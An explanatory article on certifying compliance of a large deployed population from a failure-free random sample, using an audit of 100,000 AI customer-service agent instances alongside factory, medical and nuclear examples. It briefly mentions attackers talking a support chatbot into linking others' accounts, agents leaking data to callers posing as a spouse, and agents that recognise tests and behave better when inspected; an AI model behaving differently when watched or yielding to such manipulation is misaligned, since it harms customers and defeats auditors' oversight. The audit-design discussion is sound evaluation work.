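# Certifying the compliance rate of a large deployed population from a sample with no failures

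## The question a failure-free sample answers

Zero-failure sampling is a method for certifying a large population from a small random sample. An inspector tests each sampled item against a written standard and issues a certificate only if none fails. The inspector certifies only that, at a stated level of confidence, at least a stated share of the population meets the standard. To certify a share of at least 95% at 95% confidence, the inspector needs 59 items without a failure, and that number is nearly the same for a population of ten thousand as for one of ten million.

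The method comes from factories, where engineers had to accept or refuse shipments of parts without testing every part. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now use the same arithmetic. It appeals to anyone who must audit many running copies of an AI agent, because inspecting one copy properly can take hours and an operator may run far more copies than any auditor could inspect.

### An auditor and 100,000 agents

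Suppose an operator runs 100,000 instances of one AI customer-service agent. They all use the same underlying model, but each has its own configuration, its own memory and its own tool permissions, so that one instance can only look up the status of an order while another can reset a password or read out a billing address. The standard is that no instance discloses a customer's data without an identity check. An auditor has the budget to inspect a few hundred instances and wants to say something about all 100,000. (The worry is not far-fetched, if TechJutsu's *Meta AI Breach Exposes a New Security Gap* (2026), a vendor's press release, relays the news reports correctly: attackers talked Meta's support chatbot into linking other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses.)

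The population is everything the certificate covers, here all 100,000 instances. An instance that does not meet the standard is a failure, and it counts once, whether it has given away one address or ten thousand. The compliance rate is the share of the population that meets the standard. If 2,000 of the 100,000 instances fail, the compliance rate is 98%. Industrial inspectors usually measure the share that fails instead. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), a classic work on factory inspection, calls this share the "fraction defective". If 10 lamps in a lot of 1,000 are too dim, the fraction defective is 1% and the compliance rate is 99%.

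Nobody knows the true compliance rate, and the auditor could learn it exactly only by inspecting every instance. The auditor can instead fix a required rate in advance, which is the minimum share the certificate will claim, and then draw a random sample, meaning one in which chance alone decides which instances are included. Dodge and Romig picture a bowl of numbered chips, one for each piece, which the inspector mixes thoroughly before drawing. An auditor today would use a list of instance identifiers and a random number generator. Three hundred instances chosen by the operator are not a random sample, so the auditor cannot use the arithmetic to generalise from them, even if they all comply.

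The confidence level describes the auditor's procedure. It is one minus the largest chance that the procedure certifies a population whose compliance rate is below the required rate. If a population falls short, an auditor who follows a 95% procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying it. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the population at hand meets the required rate.

An inspection may miss a failure. The detection probability is the chance that inspecting a failing instance exposes the failure. For example, an instance might give out data only to callers who say they are the account holder's spouse. If the auditor tries that story in half of all inspections, the detection probability for this instance is 50%.

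| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Size of the population | 100,000 |
| n | Number of instances the auditor inspects | 59, or up to a few hundred |
| p | Compliance rate (true, unknown) | Somewhere between 0 and 100% |
| p0 | Required rate | 95% |
| C | Confidence level | 95% |
| s | Detection probability | 1, if the test never misses |

In the shorthand 95/95, the first number is the required compliance rate and the second is the confidence level. Other writers reverse the order, which matters when the two numbers differ. For example, *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to age-estimation software, puts the confidence level first.

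### Three claims that sound alike

An operator who finds no failures in 300 inspections can use the zero-failure rule to claim that at least 95% of instances comply, but not that all of them do or that the average instance rarely errs.

A clean sample of 300 cannot establish that none of the 100,000 instances fails. Suppose exactly one is bad. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it, so the auditor will almost certainly see no failures. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to inspect 95,000 instances. Dodge and Romig wrote that an inspector who samples has accepted that the purpose is not to make sure every piece conforms. They also warned that sampling may be the wrong tool for characteristics of vital importance where inspecting every piece is feasible. Before any sampling starts, the auditor could reasonably ask the operator whether the disclosure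 of personal data belongs in that category.

A correct 95/95 certificate is compatible with as many as 5,000 failing instances in the population of 100,000. If each of those handles 100 conversations a week, together they handle half a million. The auditor can require a higher compliance rate, but must then inspect more instances. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* gives the required sample, with no failures, as about 600 for 99.5% and about 1,500 for 99.8%, both at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 99.8% allows 200 failing instances. Which of these rates is good enough is not a statistical question, since the answer depends on how much harm one failing instance can do.

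A certificate of this kind gives a floor for the compliance rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be well above the floor. An auditor would expect fifty-nine clean inspections from a population in which 99.99% comply, and the same result is fairly common at 99%. Dodge and Romig made the same point about their own tables, which use the number of defects in a sample to decide what the inspector does next, not to estimate the quality of the lot.

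The claim about the average instance is the easiest of the three to make by mistake, because AI researchers commonly use "compliance rate" to mean an average. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a compliance rate of 88.6% for the model GPT-OSS over 4,290 trials and 59.2% for DeepSeek over 4,175. Each trial is a fresh run of the same model, so the percentage measures how often that model kept to the rule, not the share of deployed copies that comply. Work that certifies AI systems often has a similar target. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) certifies how reliably one system's top-ranked answer is acceptable. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), applies the zero-failure rule and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure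 rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. An auditor of instances would use the same formula, but these episodes are all runs of a single policy in a simulated environment, so the conclusion is about how often that policy fails.

Two populations can have the same average rate of disclosure but very different compliance rates. Suppose that in one population of 100,000 instances, 95,000 never disclose data to an unverified caller and 5,000 always do. In another, all 100,000 instances disclose data to 5% of unverified callers, more or less at random. The average rate of disclosure is 5% in both. Because the standard forbids any disclosure without a check, the compliance rate is 95% in the first population and zero in the second. An auditor who places a single unverified call to each sampled instance cannot tell the two populations apart, because each call has a 5% chance of producing a leak in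 either. Fifty-nine such calls without a leak would be evidence about the average rate of disclosure, but not about how many instances comply. To certify a share of instances, the auditor has to examine each sampled instance thoroughly enough to find out whether it is a failure.

A certified share also gives little information about the average. If 95% of instances comply, the other 5% may still leak at every opportunity, and if those are the busiest instances, they could account for most of the operator's traffic.

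A low average leak rate is limited comfort when the volume is large. At one leak per 10,000 unverified calls, a million such calls a day would still produce about 100 leaks a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem for a single model, which may give only safe responses in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The paper extrapolates from the queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour, and does so successfully across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than were tested. This method forecasts rare events in one model's output. The auditor's question is different, and an operator with 100,000 instances probably needs answers to both.

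### Telephone parts and tolerance limits

The zero-failure rule comes from acceptance sampling, the practice of deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole batch of goods. Its statistical form dates from the 1920s, at Bell Telephone Laboratories and Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on quality control, Harold Dodge wondered how many samples an inspector needs from a lot of materials and began to draw up tables. Harry Romig later joined him. In a recollection reprinted in the American Society for Quality's *Harold F. Dodge*, Dodge described "great pressures to save money" and to keep the methods simple enough for the shop floor.

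The central idea, which Dodge and Romig date to 1924, is that the consumer specifies the worst tolerable quality for a lot and an acceptable chance of letting a lot of that quality through. That chance, called the "consumer's risk", determines how large the sample must be for any given number of permitted defects. Their 1929 paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, sets out the version of this scheme that protects the consumer with as little inspection as possible, and they published the full tables in 1941.

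Their "lot" is a population, their tolerance of 3% defective is a required rate of 97%, and their consumer's risk of 0.10, the value they found most useful in practice, is a confidence level of 90%. For a lot of 1,000 pieces with those requirements, they list a plan that inspects 75 pieces and allows no defects, which is the zero-failure rule at 97/90. They did not recommend this plan. For product of the quality they expected, a plan that allows two defects among 170 pieces required less total inspection because it rejected fewer good lots.

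The Second World War spread the method well beyond the telephone business. Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for US Army Ordnance in 1942, and the American military kept using sampling tables for procurement after the war.

The other origin is the theory of tolerance limits, developed by Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton. Walter Shewhart, the Bell Laboratories physicist who founded statistical quality control, had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Wilks laid the foundations of the theory in response in 1941, according to *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography. A tolerance limit is a value computed from a sample that, with stated confidence, bounds at least a stated share of the population's measurements. Wilks worked with measured quantities, such as the length of a part or the time an agent takes to answer,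 rather than sorting pieces into good and defective as Dodge and Romig did.

Wilks showed that the smallest and largest measurements in a sample can serve as such limits, and that the guarantee holds for any continuous distribution. In an example from Mosteller (1968), *Wilks, S. S.*, with 10 measurements, the probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and the largest. That confidence is too low for most purposes, but a larger sample raises it.

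Wilks's result, like the auditor's certificate, is about a share of the population. In 1952, Proschan, at the US National Bureau of Standards, compared intervals used to locate a population's mean with intervals used to state what proportion of the population falls inside them. The two kinds of interval have different widths because they serve different purposes. An inspector who reports a mean, however accurate, has not answered a client who asked about a share.

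### Fifty-nine inspections and four assumptions

For a 95/95 certificate, the auditor of the customer-service agents draws 59 instances at random and certifies if all 59 meet the standard. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* gives the exact solution as 58.4 and rounds it up to 60 for convenience, but 59 is the smallest whole number that suffices. If exactly 5,000 of the 100,000 instances were failures, the chance that all 59 sampled instances met the standard would be slightly less than 5%.

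That figure rests on four assumptions. The first is that the test is sound, meaning that any instance that passes meets the standard (s = 1). Dodge and Romig explicitly assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect. That was reasonable for checking a metal part with a gauge, but it is much less safe for evaluating a conversation with an AI agent.

The inspections must also be independent, meaning that for a given compliance rate, one result does not change the probability of the others. If the auditor takes all 59 instances from a single client's account, where they share one configuration template, the 59 clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

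The certificate is also valid only if the chance of failure stays the same from the inspection to the end of the period it covers, a condition called stationarity. If an operator rewrites the agents' instructions a week after the audit, the auditor has not inspected the system that is now running.

Finally, inspection must not change behaviour. Dodge and Romig did not have to worry about this, because a telephone part is the same on the inspector's bench as in the exchange. But an AI agent may be able to tell from the wording of a request that it is being tested, and carry out an identity check it would have skipped for a real caller.

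## How many clean inspections are needed

If all four assumptions hold, the number 59 follows from a calculation that fits on a pocket calculator.

### From one draw to fifty-nine

Suppose that exactly 95% of the customer-service agents comply. An agent drawn at random then has a 95% chance of passing. In a very large population, removing one agent hardly changes the compliance rate, so a second agent has almost the same chance, and both pass with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Ten agents all pass about 60% of the time. The chance that every agent passes is 5.10% for 58 agents and 4.85% for 59, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings it below 5%.

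This calculation covers only a population at exactly 95% compliance, but the confidence level depends on the largest chance of certifying any population that falls short. A clean sample becomes more likely as the compliance rate rises, so no population below 95% can pass more often than one at exactly 95%, and the auditor only has to check that boundary. At 90% compliance, for example, all 59 draws pass in about one audit in 500.

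In general, n random draws from a population with compliance rate p all pass with probability p^n (p multiplied by itself n times). The auditor therefore needs an n for which

p0^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and dividing by ln p0, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p0)

For 95/95 the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The same formula gives the other sample sizes that auditors are likely to want:

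| Required rate (p0) | Clean inspections for 95% confidence | Clean inspections for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A table in *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* lists the same sample sizes of 29, 44, 59 and 90, because the theory of tolerance limits leads to the same inequality.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the sample size by about half. Raising the required compliance rate from 95% to 99% takes five times as many inspections, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as many. These sample sizes apply only if every inspected instance passes. An auditor who wants to tolerate a failure or two needs a larger sample from the start.

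A weak claim needs only a very small sample. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the formula to plan small medical trials. In its example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common initial dose, and a researcher wants early evidence that a protective treatment brings the rate below 31%. At 90% confidence the formula gives 6.2, so seven patients with no hearing loss are enough. For an auditor, this corresponds to a required compliance rate of only 69%, which few people would accept for a deployed product.

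### From the sample back to the claim

Often the budget fixes the number of inspections, and the auditor wants to know how strong a claim they would support. The same equation answers this when solved for the rate instead of the sample size. Write u for the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at the chosen confidence. Then (1 − u)^n = 1 − C, and so

u = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

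With 59 clean inspections and 95% confidence, the upper bound u on the failure rate is 4.95%. With 300 it is 0.994%, so an auditor who finds no failures in 300 inspections can certify 99/95 (at least 99% compliance with 95% confidence).

This limit is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate for any number of observed failures. If the auditor finds x failures among n instances, the limit is the failure rate u at which a sample of n would contain x or fewer failures with probability 1 − C. This probability is a sum of terms, one for each number of failures from zero to x. When x is zero, the only term is (1 − u)^n, and Carter and Woolson obtain their formula this way.

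The connection matters because the Clopper–Pearson interval is by far the most widely used "exact" interval, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). Exact intervals are calculated directly from the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of failures in n independent draws), and their true confidence never drops below the stated level. Some regulators insist on them for that reason. Their usual disadvantage is that they overshoot the stated confidence, but the 59-instance plan overshoots only trivially, giving 95.15% confidence instead of 95%.

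The textbook margin-of-error formula, by contrast, is useless here. It takes the observed failure rate and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error. With no failures, both the rate and the standard error are zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, wrongly implying that the sample proves the whole population compliant.

Statistical software may seem to contradict the figure of 59 inspections, because most programs report two-sided intervals by default. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When no failures are observed, the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 59 clean inspections, such a program shows an upper limit of about 6.1% on the failure rate, and an auditor could conclude that the sample was too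 small. Under this stricter convention, 72 clean inspections would be needed. But the certificate claims only that compliance is at least 95%, so the one-sided limit is the right one. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a recent hospital study, mislabels its limits of 3/n as two-sided, although 3/n is the one-sided figure and the two-sided one is about 3.7/n.

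### The rule of three

Many doctors and drug-safety staff know the figure 3/n as the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers an event, the upper 95% limit on the event's rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from the equation for u, (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = −2.9957. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so n × u is close to 2.9957. Rounding that to 3 gives u ≈ 3/n.

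Each of the two steps makes the limit slightly too large, so the shortcut always errs on the cautious side.

| Clean observations (n) | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |

Above 30 observations, the rule and the exact calculation differ by less than half a percentage point, and the difference is negligible for large samples. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) applies the rule to a screening programme that had tested 13,000 newborns for a rare genetic disorder without a false alarm. The rule puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3 in 13,000, and the exact calculation gives 2.9954 in 13,000.

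Other confidence levels need a different numerator, about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. An auditor can also use the rule to choose a sample size. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one instance in 100 fails takes about 3 × 100 = 300 clean inspections (the exact number is 299).

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule of three well known in medicine with a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They had in mind cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects, or an airline that has never had a fatal accident. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells their main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a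 new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's reaction rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the rate of the old agent.

The report contains almost no information about which agent is safer, because even with the old agent, 167 patients in a row would have no reaction about 78% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse than the old one, the radiologists would need close to 2,000 patients without a reaction.

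Hanley and Lippman-Hand probably did not invent the rule, although Quigley, Revie and Dawson credit them with it in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Winkler and his co-authors also cite a 1981 note by Thomas Louis for the same result. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. The underlying arithmetic is certainly older than any of these, since Dodge and Romig were computing zero-defect plans in the 1920s.

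In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the 3/n rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. The researchers found that the true risk could still be as high as 0.4% for the largest series and 12% for the smallest (3/n gives 12% for 25 operations). They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

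Drug companies now use the rule to meet regulatory requirements when a feared side effect has not appeared in trials, but Hammad and colleagues give an example where it is not useful. Suppose 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each (3,000 patient-years) and none develops liver failure. The upper limit is then 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. But in people who do not take the drug, liver failure occurs about once in 100,000 patient-years. The trials have ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal one, so the drug could multiply the risk by 50 and the trials could still show no cases. An auditor faces the same problem whenever the tolerable failure rate is far below 3/n.

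A clean sample also has to be realistic to expect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected among those patients anyway, so the study added comparison groups instead of relying on a count of zero.

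### When the population is small

In the calculations so far, each draw has the same chance of finding a failure. That would be exactly true if the auditor returned each instance to the pool after inspecting it. In a real audit nobody inspects the same instance twice, so each clean inspection removes a compliant instance and makes the next draw more likely to find a failure. The auditor therefore needs fewer inspections for the same confidence.

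If D of the N instances are failures, the chance that n draws without replacement are all clean is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric formula. The first factor is the compliance rate and every later factor is smaller, so the product is never larger than the p^n of the simpler calculation. An auditor who ignores the correction and inspects 59 instances therefore always inspects enough, but may inspect more than necessary.

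A population of 100 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that six instances fail and the auditor inspects 39, leaving 61 uninspected. The sample is clean only if all six failures are among those 61. The first failure is there with probability 61/100. Given that, 60 uninspected places remain among the other 99, so the second is there with probability 60/99, the third with probability 59/98, and so on:

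61/100 × 60/99 × 59/98 × 58/97 × 57/96 × 56/95 = 0.0466

This equals the formula above but has far fewer factors to multiply. With 39 inspections the result is below 5%, while 38 would leave a 5.16% chance of missing all six. So 39 clean inspections rule out six or more failures at 95% confidence.

If the population contains five failures instead, 39 inspections are no longer enough. With 45 inspections the chance of missing all five is

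55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 = 0.0462

and with 44 it is 5.07%, so the auditor needs 45.

The right number depends on the wording of the certificate. In a population of 100, "at least 95% of instances comply" is true with five failures and false with six, so the auditor must rule out six or more, which takes 39 inspections. "More than 95% comply", or equivalently "fewer than 5% fail", is already false with five failures, so it takes 45. The confidence level used here is defined for populations below the required rate, so it matches the first wording. The wording matters more in a very small population. With 20 instances, "at least 95%" allows one failure and takes 16 inspections, whereas "more than 95%" allows none and takes 19.

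| Population (N) | Inspections for "at least 95% comply" | Inspections for "more than 95% comply" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 19 |
| 100 | 39 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 59 |

At a population of 1,000 the correction saves only two or three inspections, and by 10,000 it saves none, because a few dozen inspections barely change the failure rate among the remaining instances. In the population of 100 with six failures, 38 clean inspections leave 62 instances, of which six fail, so the failure rate among them rises from 6% to 9.7%. In a population of 100,000 with 5,000 failures, 58 clean inspections raise it only from 5% to 5.003%. The last inspection is then almost exactly as informative as the first, as the simple formula assumes. If the population were a hundred times larger, the failure rate at the last inspection would be even closer to 5%.

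The correction depends on the share of the population inspected, so it matters again when the required rate is very high. To certify 99.9% in a population of 1,000, the simple formula gives 2,995 inspections, three times the size of the population. The hypergeometric formula gives 777 for "at least 99.9%", which allows one failure. Even with 100,000 instances, the correction reduces the 2,995 to about 2,920 or 2,950, depending on how the claim is worded, because the sample is about 3% of the population.

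If the claim is about a number of failures rather than a share, the inspections needed keep growing with the population. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 agents wants a certificate that no more than ten of them fail. The auditor then has to rule out eleven or more failures, which takes about 23,800 clean inspections. With a million agents and the same limit, it takes about 238,000.

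## Tolerance limits for measured scores

The zero-failure rule uses only whether each inspected instance passed. Many inspections also produce a number, such as a score for the most harmful reply or the time an instance took to act. Suppose the standard for the customer-service agents also requires an instance to lock an account within 10 seconds of a customer reporting it stolen. The auditor runs the same set of test calls on each of 59 sampled instances and records each instance's slowest time. The longest of these 59 times is 6.2 seconds, so all 59 passed. The auditor can also claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the 100,000 instances take no longer than 6.2 seconds on this test.

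The 6.2 seconds is a tolerance limit, and the reasoning behind it goes back to Wilks's 1941 paper "Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits".

### Why the largest of 59 values is enough

The order statistics of a sample are its values sorted from smallest to largest. Wilks's argument uses only their order. Each instance in the population has a percentile, the share of the population that is faster than it. The median instance is at 50% and the slowest is at nearly 100%. The percentile of a randomly drawn instance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, because every 10-point range, such as 40% to 50%, contains a tenth of the population.

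Now write W for the share of the population that lies below the largest of n sampled values. W is at most t only if all n instances come from the fastest share t of the population, so

P(W ≤ t) = t^n

The fraction of the population that lies below the largest of n sampled values follows the Beta(n, 1) distribution, whose density at t is n × t^(n−1) and whose mean is n/(n + 1). With 59 values, the chance that less than 95% of the population lies below the largest is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. On average, 98.3% of the population lies below it.

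The calculation does not depend on the shape of the population because it uses shares of the population rather than times in seconds. If the slowest thousand instances each took an hour instead of 20 seconds, their ranks and the calculation would stay the same. The limit would change if the sample included one of them, because the sample maximum would then be an hour.

Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, tested the method on a lognormal population, which has a long upper tail, with a 95th percentile of 27.7. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values, rounding 58.4 down where engineers usually round it up. The largest value exceeded the true 95th percentile in 949 samples, the number the formula predicts for samples of 58. But the largest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, so two auditors applying the method correctly to the same population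 could report very different limits.

The derivation assumes that no two instances have exactly the same value. Harm scores are often whole numbers, so many instances share the same score. Suppose that 94% of instances score 0 and 6% score 7. In 97.4% of samples of 59, the largest score is 7, and the whole population lies at or below it. In the other 2.6%, the largest score is 0, and the auditor is wrong because only 94% of the population lies at or below it. This error rate is below the permitted 5%.

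Ties make the method more conservative, provided the claim is about scores "at or below" the largest sampled value rather than "below" it. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, proved the limits for every continuous population, then modified them to hold for any population. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, gives the modern version, in which the Beta distribution is exact when there are no ties and a worst case when there are.

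### The zero-failure rule as a tolerance limit

Wilks's result requires the same 59 items as the zero-failure rule because the sample maximum is at or below the standard's limit L (10 seconds in the example) exactly when every sampled value is, which means that all n instances passed.

Suppose that fewer than 95% of instances meet the limit L, but all 59 in the sample do. Then the sample maximum is at or below L, so less than 95% of the population is at or below that maximum. By Wilks's result, the chance of this is at most 5%. An auditor who compares the maximum with L therefore has the same protection as one who counts failures without recording times.

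Pál and Makai call the counting version the sign test, because it records only which side of the limit each value falls on. The discarded measurements can be useful. If the operator later promises 7 seconds instead of 10, the 59 recorded times already support a 95/95 certificate for the new limit, because the longest was 6.2 seconds. An auditor who had recorded only passes at 10 seconds would have to test again.

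Neither version limits how slow the remaining 5% can be. In another part of their simulation, Pál and Makai took one sample of 58, whose largest value was about 45, and compared it with 1,000 further samples. Of these, 224 had a higher maximum, even though the first maximum must have been near the 99.6th percentile, far above the 95th that a 95/95 claim needs.

### Using the second, third or fourth largest value

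The maximum depends on a single extreme value. An auditor who wants a steadier limit can take more measurements and use the second largest. That limit is too low only if at most one sampled value comes from the top 5% of the population. The chance of this is the sum of two binomial terms, one for no such value and one for exactly one:

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

The sum is 5.2% with 92 values and just under 5% with 93. The same sum applies to an acceptance plan that allows one failure among 93. For the r-th largest value, the sum has r terms, and the share of the population below that value follows a Beta(n − r + 1, r) distribution.

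In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) calculated how far each limit overshoots the true 95th percentile, on average, when the population is normally distributed. The last column of the table gives this average overshoot in standard deviations.

| Value used as the limit | Sample size for 95/95 | Average share of the population below it | Average overshoot (normal population) |
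|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 98.3% | 0.67 |
| Second largest | 93 | 97.9% | 0.47 |
| Third largest | 124 | 97.6% | 0.39 |
| Fourth largest | 153 | 97.4% | 0.34 |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 97.3% | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few increases in rank. Hallee and Metzroth recommended using the fourth largest of 153 values for safety calculations at Idaho National Laboratory, as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. The auditor has to choose the rank before seeing the data, because picking whichever limit looks best afterward invalidates the 95% confidence level.

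A value can be too low as well as too high. For example, an instance that locks an account in a tenth of a second may have skipped the identity check. Bounding 95% of the population between the smallest and largest measured values takes 93 measurements, the same number as an upper limit at the second largest value. The n sorted values divide the population into n + 1 blocks: one below the smallest, one above the largest, and one between each pair of neighbours. The blocks vary in size from sample to sample, but the combined share of any two has the same distribution. Both methods leave out two blocks, either the top two or one at each end, so they need the same number of measurements.

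*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) contains graphs for samples of up to 500, which an inspector could read by the number of blocks left out.

*Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling* (Mui and Kozlowski, 2017) gives a different two-sided sample size, 146, for an interval with at most 2.5% of the population above it and at most 2.5% below. This is stricter than the condition for 93, which is only that at most 5% lies outside the interval in total.

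### Fifty-nine simulated accidents

The best-documented use of these limits is in nuclear licensing. American rules require the owner of a reactor to show that if a large pipe breaks and the core loses its coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel will stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Engineers can't test this on a working plant, so they simulate the accident with a computer code.

The older approach was to give the code deliberately unfavourable assumptions. Pál and Makai point out that in a complicated process analysts often cannot foresee which assumption is unfavourable, and that two assumptions that are each cautious alone may not be cautious together. A "best-estimate" analysis instead uses realistic assumptions and treats the uncertainty statistically.

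The engineers first list the inputs they are unsure of and give each a probability distribution. Zhang, Szilard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparisons of Wilks’ and Monte Carlo Methods*, used eleven, including the reactor's power, the temperature of the emergency cooling water and how well the fuel conducts heat. A program then draws a random value for each input, runs the code and records the highest cladding temperature, repeating this until it has 59 results. If the highest of the 59 is below 2,200 °F, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all such runs would stay below that temperature.

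The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs. Mui and Kozlowski varied 31 inputs and also needed 59 runs, because each run produces a single draw from the population of possible results. This makes the method attractive when each run takes a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues call it the de facto industry standard. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation.

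The regulation requires only "high probability". Shockling, an engineer at the reactor maker Westinghouse, explains in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* that the US industry has come to read this as 95/95. He also tested the method against a known answer by treating 2,725 results from earlier accident simulations as the whole population, with a true 95th percentile of 1,771 °F. He then simulated 10,000 analyses, each with 59 results drawn at random, and repeated the exercise with larger samples.

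| Results per analysis | Value used as the limit | Average limit | Average overshoot | Standard deviation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 1,921 °F | 150 °F | 101 °F |
| 124 | Third highest | 1,859 °F | about 90 °F | 62 °F |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 1,839 °F | about 70 °F | 46 °F |

The limit was at or above the true percentile in 94.9% of the analyses with 59 results, very close to the intended 95%, although the temperatures did not follow a normal curve. Mui and Kozlowski got a similar result from 1,000 runs of a different code. The maximum exceeded the 95th percentile in 949 of 1,000 subsamples of 59, and in 948 after they changed the input distributions.

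So the method does achieve its confidence level, but only by setting a limit that is usually much too high. If the rule had allowed only 1,900 °F, Shockling's population would have met it comfortably at the 95% level, but many of the 59-run analyses would still have failed.

Zhang and colleagues found overshoots of about 93, 141 and 162 K at three stages of a fuel cycle, when they split 1,023 runs at each stage into eleven groups of 93 and took the most extreme run in each group. They regard this as lost operating margin and would prefer to run the code a thousand times or more. (Their comparison is somewhat harsh on Wilks's method. They used the top value of 93 because they had two outputs to bound, whereas for temperature alone the second highest would have been enough.)

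Shockling argues that a regulator should want larger samples too. The tolerance limit is too low in about 5% of analyses whatever the sample size, but with more runs the shortfall is smaller. Mui and Kozlowski see no benefit in higher ranks for licensing, where the most extreme value is the one to compare with the regulatory limit. If the hottest of 59 runs is far below the regulatory limit, their view is reasonable, because more runs would only confirm a pass. When the margin is thin, a plant that is safe enough can easily fail on 59 runs, and the larger sample is probably worth running.

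In all these analyses, the population consists of the code's outputs, not real accidents. Shockling examined the effect of errors in the code. When he added a random error with a standard deviation of 80 °F to each result, the average 59-run limit rose by 31 °F and the confidence rose to 96.9%, because random errors spread the values out and raise the maximum. A code that ran 80 °F too hot, with a smaller random error, raised the confidence to 99.7%. By the same logic, a code that ran too cold would lower it. An auditor who scores harm can therefore tolerate a somewhat erratic grader, but not a consistently lenient one.

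### Several measurements at once

An auditor may want limits on two quantities, such as response time and a disclosure score. If 4% of instances are too slow and a different 4% disclose too much, each limit holds for 96% of the population, but only 92% of instances meet both. Pál and Makai warn that testing related outputs separately can lead to wrong decisions about safety.

Confidence is also lower when the same results must bound two quantities at once. Besides temperature, Shockling's simulations recorded how much of the cladding oxidised, which has its own legal limit. With 59 results, the maximum temperature and the maximum oxidation each bounded their own 95th percentile in about 95% of analyses, but both did so in only 92.3%. If the two quantities had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 90.5%. They tend to rise together, so the two bounds often failed in the same analyses.

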